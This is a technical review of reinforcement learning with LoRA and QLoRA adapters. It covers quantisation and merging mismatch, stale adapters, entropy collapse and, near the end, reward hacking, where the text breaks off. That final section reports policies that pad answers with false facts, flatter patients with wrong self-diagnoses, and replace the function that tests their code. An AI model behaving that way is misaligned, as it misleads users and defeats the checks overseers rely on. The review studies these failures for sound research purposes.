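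Small updates to a QLoRA model can be lost when the merged weights are rounded back to 4 bits, because each base weight starts exactly on a 4-bit level. The weights of an ordinary 16-bit model lie at all points between those levels, so even a tiny update pushes a few of them over a rounding boundary, and the average change survives. This may be why *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported little loss from fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits and then rounding it to 4 bits. The model's average score on mathematics problems rose from 0.473 to 0.594 with training and was still 0.581 after rounding. Merging a QLoRA adapter into a 16-bit copy of the expanded weights is safer, but it gives up the memory that QLoRA saved.

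### Forty-eight of fifty-one checkpoints

A check from October 2026 suggests that merging often matters even in bf16. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) set a limit in advance on how much merging could change a checkpoint's results, and only 3 of their 51 checkpoints stayed within it. They reran almost all of their experiments with the adapters unmerged.

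Gupta and colleagues used rank-8 adapters to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained a hint about which option was right. They compared four methods, only one of which was reinforcement learning. That method samples answers and rewards them by a fixed rule, with no learned reward model. The other three train the model to reproduce its own answers, activations or attention patterns from the prompt without the hint.

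The result therefore isn't a failure rate for RLHF. Many of the adapters were also trained at low learning rates, such as 0.000003 or 0.000005, and small updates are the most likely to be lost to rounding. An adapter that has moved further might survive merging better.

Rounding error from merging can still affect the choice of learning rate. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their learning-rate selection without merging, the best rate was about three times higher in two of ten cases. They had also changed how they read the answers of the model in those two cases, so merging may not fully explain the difference. Even so, someone who tunes on merged checkpoints could end up choosing the rate whose updates lose the least to rounding.

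Checking whether merging the adapter changes the log-probabilities takes little compute. The trainer can score the same few hundred responses with the adapter merged and unmerged, then compare the results. If the difference is much larger than the difference between two unmerged passes that use different kernels, the sampling engine should keep the adapter separate.

### Stale and incomplete adapters

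A transfer can also fail partway through a run, so that the sampler keeps generating from an old adapter while the trainer continues to update its own. An adapter that never arrives leaves the reward flat, but this failure may not, because the old adapter may be fairly good.

A stale adapter usually shows up in the importance weights. Rounding causes a gap between sampler and trainer that is present from the start and changes slowly, whereas a stale adapter causes one that widens with each update and closes suddenly when a transfer succeeds. With several engines, the gap may appear only in responses from one of them, so it helps to log the weights for each engine separately.

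Version numbers catch many of these failures. Before an evaluation on dedicated engines, Miles loads the new weights onto each engine and checks that the engine reports the expected version. RadixArk explains that one engine with older weights would otherwise silently mix two policies in the score. In runs where generation continues during training, Miles measures a group's age by its oldest token and can drop groups that are too old.

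A correct version number doesn't prove that every adapter matrix reached the sampler. Miles requires the trainer to build the adapter, the export code to translate the names of its matrices, and the engine to apply the matrices to the same layers. RadixArk cautions that familiar layer names don't guarantee that all three agree. If one set of matrices went missing, the sampler could run a partial adapter without raising an error.

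Miles has a stricter test for ordinary weight transfers. It fills the engine's weights with random numbers, performs the first transfer, and compares every value with the trainer's. Any weights the transfer missed are still random and won't match. The same idea would work well for adapters. B is zero in a new adapter, so a plain comparison at the start of a run would pass even if no transfer had taken place. Filling the sampler's B with noise first would expose a missed transfer.

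### Keeping the adapter separate

Speed is the main argument for merging. In small-batch tests by Tran and Yu on recent NVIDIA GPUs, keeping the adapter separate made one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model take 35 to 55% longer with vLLM's adapter code. Their software, EpiLoRA, reduces the slowdown to between 4 and 9%. It starts computing Ax while the GPU is still loading the 8-bit base weights, and adds B times the result just before the layer writes its output. The adapter stays in 16 bits, so it can't be lost in rounding to the base weights' lower precision. EpiLoRA can also store adapters in 8 or 4 bits, but 6 of 24 accuracy checks failed with that option.

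For reinforcement learning, EpiLoRA's trainer uses the engine's own 8-bit weights and sends back only the adapter after each update. Tran and Yu tested this with GRPO, rank-64 adapters and a verifiable reward on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps. Before training, its accuracy on two other sets of problems was about 50%. The gaps in the table are average differences in log-probability per token. Each kind of run had nine repeats except the last, which had six.

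| Sampler | Trainer's base weights | Importance weights | Gap, steps 1–10 | Gap, steps 181–200 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | None | 0.0055 | 0.0064 | 58.2–63.5% |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | Capped at 2 | 0.0272 | 0.0348 | 60.1–62.8% |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | Capped at 2 | 0.0173 | 0.0220 | 57.7–62.1% |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 8-bit | None | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | 58.2–64.4% |
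| 8-bit | 8-bit | None | 0.0174 | 0.0394 | 54.2–57.2% |

The uncorrected 8-bit runs ended an average of 4.9 points below the 16-bit runs, about half the gain from training. They started with a smaller mismatch between sampler and trainer than the runs in the second row, which did well, so the correction seems to have mattered more than the initial size of the mismatch. Without the correction, the mismatch more than doubled, as we'd expect if each distorted update changed the policy in a way that made the next update worse.

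Some uncorrected runs failed completely. In an earlier set of runs with an 8-bit sampler, a 16-bit trainer and no importance weights, two of three ended no better than they started, and the worst fell to 4.3%. When the sampler and trainer both used 8-bit weights, one of five uncorrected runs fell to 2.3%, while all four corrected runs with the same trainer finished above 57%.

Correcting the mismatch took less compute than removing it. On an H100, a run with importance weights took 3.1 GPU-hours, compared with 4.2 for the sampler with 16-bit activations and 3.2 for 16-bit training. On a smaller GPU, where the engine and trainer shared one copy of the weights, the closely matched sampler ended 3.4 points below 16-bit training. Tran and Yu could not establish whether sharing the copy caused the gap. They also note that 200 steps can't rule out a later collapse.

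Miles takes a similar approach with larger models. In its recipe for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, the trainer keeps a 16-bit base, the engine serves an 8-bit copy, and the adapter stays unquantised on both sides. The two copies of the base still differ, as in the table's second row, so the recipe needs importance weights.

Miles can also make the two programs compute identical log-probabilities for the sampled tokens. In this mode, both use the same attention kernel and matrix routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and the engine scores each finished response again in a single pass. Generation is slower, and the mode covers only the dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It can't help with a stale adapter, because the engine would still be computing probabilities from old weights.

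None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. The importance weight doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so the correction should also work in RLHF. Chat responses are often shorter than long mathematical solutions, so errors multiply over fewer tokens.

### Whether 4-bit noise can help

If the sampler and trainer share the same 4-bit weights, rounding causes no weight mismatch between them, but training starts from a model slightly different from the unquantised one. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference helps because rounding errors raise the entropy of the token probabilities, which makes the policy explore more.

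The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with rank-32 adapters, a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Besides NF4, they included two newer 4-bit formats. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights its own scale, and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with a more precise scale.

| Base weights | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 61.2% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 88.1% |
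| NF4 (QLoRA) | 57.5% | 76.1% | 70.5% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 | 59.8% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4 | 59.4% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with added noise | – | 83.7% | – | 90.8% |

Full fine-tuning reached 84.4% and 91.2%. The noise in the last row is random, changes on every pass through the model, and shrinks during training. It is meant to add variety, because rounding makes the same errors every time.

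The table doesn't support a general claim that 4-bit noise is good, although the 3-billion-parameter model gained a lot with NVFP4 and the policy's entropy was higher with 4-bit weights, especially early in training. NF4 lowered the starting accuracy most in both models, so it probably disturbed them most, but it only tied with 16-bit LoRA at 3 billion parameters and scored 3.1 points lower at 7 billion. MXFP4 scored lower than 16-bit LoRA at both sizes. If noise itself were the benefit, it would be odd for only the NVFP4 models to gain.

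Larger experiments on harder problems also gave mixed results. Average scores over four benchmarks were 35.7% with 16-bit LoRA and 37.0% with NVFP4 for a 7-billion-parameter model, 40.2% and 40.5% at 14 billion, and 42.2% and 41.4% at 32 billion. The added noise raised the two larger models' scores to 42.0% and 45.6% but lowered the smallest model's to 36.4%. Two of the four benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so differences of about a point mean little.

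A more serious problem is that the 4-bit runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and the 16-bit adapters used 0.000005. Huang and colleagues chose the lower rate for the 16-bit runs because they collapsed late in training at higher rates. When both used the lower rate, NVFP4 did only marginally better than 16-bit. Much of the 4-bit runs' faster learning may therefore come from larger steps.

At a learning rate of 0.00003, their 4-bit runs stayed stable while 16-bit ones often collapsed, which they see as another benefit of noise. This may not hold generally, because 16-bit adapters trained without trouble at 0.00001 in Hugging Face's SmolLM3 run and in the ordinary LoRA runs of Yin and colleagues. Something else about the setup may have made the 16-bit runs fragile. On GSM8K, for instance, they used each batch for four updates, which makes training more sensitive to the step size.

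### The evidence that quantisation harms

Kumar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in November 2025. They trained four Qwen3 base models on MATH problems using GRPO and a verifiable reward with a small formatting bonus. One setup used full fine-tuning with the attention weights rounded to 8 bits on every forward pass. The optimiser updated a higher-precision copy of the weights, using gradients that did not account for the rounding. Another setup used QLoRA at rank 8. The scores are average rewards on five mathematics benchmarks.

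| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Full fine-tuning, rounded to 8 bits | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| 16-bit training, then rounded to NF4 | 0.223 | 0.369 | 0.527 | 0.581 |

QLoRA scored below 16-bit full fine-tuning at every model size, though by only 0.001 at 4 billion parameters. It beat rounding a finished model to 4 bits in three of the four cases. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend QLoRA or rounding after training, and warn against introducing rounding suddenly during reinforcement learning.

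These results don't isolate the effect of 4-bit noise on adapters because there was no 16-bit LoRA run. QLoRA's lower scores could come from the adapter, its rank or its learning rate, which was 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues say the adapter needed the higher rate to learn despite the quantisation noise, but a 16-bit adapter would also have needed a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

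Rounding noise is also unlikely to explain the 8-bit results, because 8-bit rounding is much finer than 4-bit, yet the 8-bit runs did worse than QLoRA at three of the four sizes. A likelier explanation is that rounding erased small weight changes, as it can in merging. At a learning rate of 0.000001, many hidden weights may never have crossed a rounding boundary, so the model that generated the responses changed less than the optimiser's copy did. QLoRA avoids this because its adapter stays in 16 bits.

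On this evidence, the reason to choose a 4-bit base is to save memory. NF4 in particular hasn't beaten 16-bit LoRA in either study.

### Separating noise from other causes

A fair experiment would compare five versions of the same base model. It would fix the rank, alpha, batch size and number of updates, run a separate learning-rate sweep for each version, and repeat each run with several seeds.

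1. Ordinary 16-bit weights.
2. NVFP4 weights in both the sampler and the trainer.
3. NVFP4 weights expanded to 16 bits in advance, so that the model has the same rounding errors but runs on the ordinary 16-bit kernels.
4. 16-bit weights plus fixed random noise of the same average size as the rounding errors.
5. 16-bit weights with the sampling temperature raised until the starting entropy matches that of the NVFP4 model, and the same temperature in the trainer's probabilities.

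If the second version beat the third, the benefit would come from the kernels or from a smaller mismatch, and logging the importance weights would help to distinguish the two. If the third and fourth both beat the first by a similar margin, noise in general would be helping. If only the third beat the first, the particular errors that NVFP4 introduces would matter. If the fifth did as well as the second, the benefit would come from higher entropy, which can be achieved by changing one sampling setting without quantising the model.

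## Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning usually lowers the policy's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities. Some of this drop is intended, since a policy that has learned the right answer should give it high probability. Entropy collapse happens when the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early and keeps producing the same responses while there are still problems it hasn't learned to solve.

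### How probability concentrates

Suppose a policy chooses among a few fixed responses, each with a score that a softmax turns into a probability. When gradient ascent raises the average reward, the score of response i changes in proportion to

pᵢ × Aᵢ,

where pᵢ is the response's probability and Aᵢ its advantage. *CGL* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, derives this rule for GRPO. The probability appears in it because the policy samples likely responses more often, so they collect more updates.

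If a policy writes a right response with a reward of 1 60% of the time and a wrong response with a reward of 0 the other 40%, the average reward is 0.6. The advantage is therefore +0.4 for the right response and −0.6 for the wrong one. The right response's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the wrong one's falls at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the gap between them widens at a rate of 0.48.

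| Chance of the right response | Entropy | Rate at which the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

As the policy's entropy falls, its samples become more alike, the advantage of the correct response shrinks, and learning almost stops. GRPO delays this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a group whose rewards are all equal still contributes nothing to learning.

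That fall in entropy does no harm, because only one response was worth keeping. Suppose instead that the policy gives a probability of 50% to one right response, 25% to another right response and 25% to a wrong one. Both right responses have an advantage of 0.25, but the policy samples the first twice as often, so its score rises twice as fast. By the time the wrong response has fallen to 1%, the first right response has about 85% and the second 14%, although both earn the same reward.

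### The covariance explanation

Cui and colleagues, who summarise their work in verl's *Recipe* (2025), explain the fall in entropy through the covariance between how likely a token is and how much advantage it earns. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) gives their result as

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov( log π, A ),

where η is the learning rate. If a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the likely one is right, the covariance is +0.20 and entropy falls. If the unlikely one is right, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises.

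According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a good base model is already well calibrated, so the tokens it assigns high probability tend to earn reward.

A few tokens cause most of the entropy collapse. *Taming Extreme Tokens* tracked 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the total covariance. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high confidence. When training excluded those tokens, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested.

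### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to the relation between entropy H and performance R,

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. A blog post named after their paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), says the data came from eleven models and three algorithms, all without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain.

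Those two percentages are close because the formula is nearly linear at low entropy. If entropy starts at 0.3, losing 73% of it should give 76% of the gain. The close fit can't show that running out of entropy stops the gains, since entropy and the gains both also change as training progresses.

Experiments that keep entropy from collapsing are better evidence. Cui and colleagues tried two methods that act only on high-covariance tokens: Clip-Cov, which drops some of those tokens from the update, and KL-Cov, which penalises divergence on them from the policy that generated the batch. They used verifiable mathematics rewards. The page mentions no adapters, so they presumably trained all the weights.

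| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Qwen2.5-32B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When plain GRPO's entropy plateaued, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high, yet KL-Cov scored better. If the formula's coefficients a and b were fixed, higher entropy would have meant a lower score. The formula seems to describe training without entropy control, and a and b can change when entropy is controlled.

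### Tokens and whole responses

Responses can differ in method even when token entropy is low. Suppose a policy chooses between two methods with equal probability at the first token of a 500-token solution, and every later token is deterministic. Its entropy averages only 0.0014 nats per token, although half its solutions use each method. A policy that always uses the same method but chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at 100 places averages 0.14 nats per token, a hundred times as much.

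For problems with a checkable answer, a more direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If it always solves one and never solves the other, both figures are 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) reports that GRPO often reaches low entropy early, with worse pass@k at large k, while moderate entropy usually goes with better pass@k than the base model's.

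A useful fall in entropy therefore raises pass@1 without lowering pass@k. When entropy falls too early, pass@k drops, or the reward levels off while many problems remain unsolved. Petrenko and colleagues found that policies with low entropy for most of training scored worse, but a difference in entropy only in the last steps hardly affected the score.

They also tested whether a trained policy could still learn. Using verifiable rewards and three seeds, they trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and then switched it to the other. Policies trained with plain GRPO learned poorly on the second task, while those that had kept their entropy did well. This matters to anyone planning several rounds of reinforcement learning on the same adapter.

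### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that better exploration can only delay collapse, because the cause is the goal of maximising expected reward. In their analysis, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes at the rate

pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

so an outcome that gets slightly ahead tends to pull further ahead, as the more likely right response did in the example above.

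The paper goes too far in claiming that the outcomes' probabilities drift apart even when all outcomes earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so by the paper's equation the probabilities don't change. The probabilities of the better outcomes can drift apart only while some worse outcome remains. The equation also leaves out KL penalties and entropy bonuses, which change the objective and can keep the policy spread over several outcomes.

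These experiments are unusually relevant because they used QLoRA. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a KL penalty and a verifiable reward. Each problem had several valid answers, and the score was the share of those answers that the policy found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
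| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The rescaling divides each reward by the answer's frequency in its group. If six of eight responses give one valid answer and two give another, the rewards become 1.33 and 4. Ordinary GRPO would give all eight responses an advantage of zero, but the rescaled rewards give the rarer answer an advantage of +1.73 and the common one −0.58.

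The results show that using a KL penalty with an adapter doesn't guarantee diverse answers. It's unclear whether the adapter helped or hurt diversity, because Sinha and colleagues report neither a full fine-tuning run nor the untrained model's score.

Rescaling is hard to apply to chat because almost every response is unique, so there are no repeats to count. Yet Sinha and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF made responses repetitive or narrowed their style. Learned rewards are another reason to expect this, because they seldom give two good responses exactly the same score. If a reward scores bulleted lists slightly higher, for example, every update favours lists.

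### Whether adapters change the picture

A search found no entropy curves comparing adapters with full fine-tuning under controlled conditions. *Structure Over Scale* compares the two but reports accuracy and the shape of the updates rather than entropy, so the collapse it describes at high rank may not involve entropy.

Khan and colleagues did compare entropy across ranks, using GRPO and a verifiable reward. The table gives the change in entropy over training.

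| Rank | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −6.7% | −13.7% | −5.5% | +37.7% | −2.0% |
| 64 | −2.7% | −67.9% | −62.1% | −3.8% | −11.0% |
| 256 | −27.0% | −92.5% | −60.1% | −31.7% | −61.5% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that low rank keeps the policy close to its starting point. The rank-8 adapters did lose less entropy, but they mostly learned less too, and a policy that learns less also loses less of it. The experiments used one seed per setting and the same learning rate and alpha throughout. The rank-256 adapters may also have taken much larger steps if the code left out the α/r scaling.

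The same runs show that a fall in entropy can accompany very different results. DeepScaleR's entropy fell 27% and its performance improved, with pass@16 on the 2024 AIME rising from 62.5% to 70.0%. Qwen2.5-Math's entropy fell about as much, but its accuracy collapsed. Llama lost almost all its entropy, yet its nine competition scores before and after training agree to within 0.1 points. Such close agreement is hard to believe for a policy that had changed so much, and the final evaluation may have used the untrained weights or a very early checkpoint.

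The higher learning rates that adapters use don't by themselves imply a faster collapse. An adapter needs roughly ten times the rate to move the policy as far as full fine-tuning does, and entropy depends on how far the policy moves. But a rate that is too high for the adapter should make things worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses an idealised update that multiplies each probability by exp(ηA), and finds that entropy changes with η at the rate

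−Cov( log π_old, A ) − η·Var(A),

with both terms measured under the updated policy. The variance term always lowers entropy, and its total effect grows with the square of the step. A step ten times too large makes this part of the loss about a hundred times as big, even if likely tokens are no better than unlikely ones.

In the more exact formula that Petrenko and colleagues derive, the change in entropy also depends on how much the gradients for different tokens overlap. An adapter changes that overlap because every gradient passes through its matrices A and B. We can't tell from theory whether this matters, but plotting entropy against reward for adapters and full fine-tuning, each at its best learning rate, would show it.

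### Slowing the fall

The simplest precaution is to make only one update per batch. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO with repeated updates lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while an algorithm that made one update per batch lost considerably less. But batches are slow to generate, and this approach uses each one only once.

The GRPO variant DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens, since a token with a 90% probability can never grow by a factor of 1.2. A token with a 1% probability can reach about 6% after ten batches under the old limit and 12% under the new one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) supports the idea with a theoretical analysis of both limits. But clipping has no effect with one update per batch, which is TRL's default, so raising the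 upper limit won't help a run that uses that setting.

Low numerical precision can undo the benefit. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to bf16 made tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower one less often. When they removed this rounding and trained in fp16, which has more significant digits than bf16, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. They attribute the problem to an upward bias in the ratio ρ. However, that bias is only about 0.01% for log-probabilities between −4 and −8, so the switch to fp16 may have mattered more than removing the rounding. Either way, keeping log-probabilities in 32 bits is a low-overhead precaution.

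An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. A fixed multiple is hard to choose because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found that GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, when its test scores also levelled off. With a fixed bonus, scores levelled off at about the same step, entropy began to swing widely and responses became somewhat longer. Computing the bonus also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position in the response. Unless the code processes the response in chunks, storing these probabilities at 32 bits takes 4.9 GB for an 8,192-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000, about as much as the 4-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

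In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes trying most of these remedies in turn on a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with LoRA and a verifiable reward. Without any remedy, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Small entropy bonuses did not stop the collapse, and large ones turned the text to noise. A higher clipping limit only delayed the fall. Combining the higher limit with Clip-Cov worked best, and entropy was settling towards 0.64 by step 750.

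Clip-Cov affects very few tokens. Verma's setting selected 0.02%, or about 13 in a batch of 64,000. But this is one person's account of single runs, and an entropy of 0.64 is more than three times the first run's starting entropy, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The best scores also came from tests of about 36 questions, and one of those scores fell from 66.7% to 55.6% when Verma retested with 500 questions.

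A KL penalty limits collapse by keeping the policy close to a reference that still has some entropy. The policy that maximises r − β·KL gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, their probabilities become 12% and 88% with a β of 0.05. With a β of 0.5, they become 45% and 55%, but the stronger penalty also limits changes that would improve the policy.

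Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in the samples. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this postpones collapse without preventing it, and arithmetic shows why. A temperature of 1.5 raises a token's probability from 10% to 19%, but once the policy has cut that probability to 1%, the same temperature raises it only to 4.5%. TRL's PPO trainer defaults to a temperature of 0.7, which does the opposite and reduces a 10% probability to 4%, so that setting is the first thing to check when a PPO run is losing variety.

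The choice of prompts affects entropy because a policy that trains repeatedly on problems it can already solve mainly reinforces tokens it already favours. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) addresses runs with few training prompts by adding data from other domains. Harder prompts can raise entropy because the correct answer is more often one to which the policy assigns low probability, which makes the covariance between log-probability and advantage negative. Prompts so hard that every response fails have no effect.

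### When entropy explodes

Entropy can also rise until the text turns to noise. The obvious cause is an entropy bonus that is too large. The risk is greater when, in many groups, every response gets the same reward. The advantages in those groups are zero, so only the bonus moves the policy on those prompts. Raising the clipping limit can have the same result. DAPO's entropy rose uncontrollably in some of Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, including one on a 32-billion-parameter model.

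Rising entropy can be harmless, since a policy that discovers new methods may become less certain for a while. It is more worrying when responses also get longer and the reward falls. Reading a few samples usually shows whether there is a problem. If nobody has added an entropy bonus or changed the clipping range, the generation settings are worth checking, because top-k sampling combined with a KL penalty can reward higher entropy.

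Once a policy's outputs have become noise, the run rarely recovers by itself. Nearly every response earns the same low reward, so the advantages vanish and the policy has nothing to learn from. It is better to return to a checkpoint from before entropy rose and lower the entropy bonus, the upper clipping limit or the learning rate.

Petrenko and colleagues propose two controllers that can raise or lower entropy. One doubles the strength of an entropy term when entropy is below its value in the first batch and halves it when entropy is above, reversing the term's sign if necessary. The other moves DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in steps of about 5% of the margin. Both kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified. However, both use the starting entropy as the target, which is doubtful if an earlier round of reinforcement learning has already depleted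 the model's entropy.

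## Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the score without improving the quality that the score was meant to measure. It is easy to miss because the reward curve keeps rising. When the reward is a learned model, researchers call the problem over-optimisation. The policy keeps finding responses that the model scores too highly, and past some point the responses get worse as the score goes up.

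### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking true quality during training would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They don't mention adapters, so they presumably trained all the weights.

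Write d for the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting point. The gold score closely followed

R = d(α − β log d),

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how soon the proxy's errors take over. A larger proxy had a smaller β and almost the same α. The proxy's own score kept growing roughly in proportion to d.

Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and the proxy's score is 0.5d.

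| KL per response | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 4.47 | 0.55 |
| 160 | 6.32 | −0.10 |

Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which here means a KL of about 20. At 7.4 times that KL, the policy is no better than when it started, although its measured score has almost tripled since the peak.

Stopping training too early loses less of the possible gain than overshooting the best KL by the same factor. Stopping at a quarter of the best KL keeps 85% of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the best KL keeps only 61%. These percentages hold for any α and β.

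The fall in true quality suggests that the proxy consistently overrates some feature of the text, and that the policy has learned to produce that feature. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, part of each rise in the score would be due to chance, but true quality would still rise with it.

### Later work on the curve

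*Direct alignment* methods such as DPO train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in KL, but a parabola in the square root of KL fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the logarithm in the formula.

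Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more drift can't bring more true reward, because the data contain no further information about which responses are good.

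The experiments that varied M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M went from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain followed √log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 12%.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy, so their KL budgets don't transfer directly to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement.

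Sun and colleagues used PPO to train small adapters on a human-preference reward and saw a similar rise and fall in win rate. For roughly the first 100 steps, reward, win rate, response length and KL all rose. After that, length mostly levelled off while KL kept growing and win rates began to fall, so a stable response length doesn't mean over-optimisation has stopped.

### What hacking looks like in small runs

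Longer answers are the most familiar sign of reward hacking. In the biographies that Sun and colleagues tested, the supervised model made about 19 factual claims per response, and the adapter trained without a KL penalty made about 34. The share of correct claims hardly fell, but the number of false claims per response rose from about 12 to about 21.

Repetition is the best-documented reward hack in adapter training with a learned reward. Santacroce and colleagues reported a policy that repeated its answers despite a KL penalty.

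Formatting can spread from one kind of task to another. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song et al., 2023) reports that its reward model gave noticeably different scores to code and to question answering, and warns that a policy may start to answer ordinary questions in the style of code. The experiments used PPO on a 176-billion-parameter model, and the paper mentions no adapters. GRPO removes part of this problem because a fixed bonus for coding prompts cancels within each group, but it doesn't help if the reward model prefers a code block to plain prose in answers to the same question.

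Fixed phrases arise in the same way. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters on a 135-million-parameter model. These adapters were made of extra neurons instead of low-rank matrices. In one toy task, a program gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each use of a word such as "indeed" or "actually". The policy soon used both words often. A learned reward model that gives slightly higher scores to responses with a cheerful opening sentence would probably make the policy use such openings often too.

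Flattery can pay better than a good answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with rank-32 LoRA adapters, GRPO and a KL penalty. In their medical task, patients suggest their own diagnosis and are wrong half the time. The policy earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. Always agreeing with the patient earns an average of

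0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so a policy that ignores the suggestion has to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well.

Wong and colleagues built two other tasks. One rewards biographies for the number of facts as well as their accuracy, and the policy learned to add false facts. The other is a coding task in which the policy can replace the function that tests its program. Reward hacking emerged in all three tasks, though no prompt or earlier training encouraged it.

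Not every degenerate run is a hack. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes training all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts. A program gave each summary a reward of

−|20 − number of characters|.

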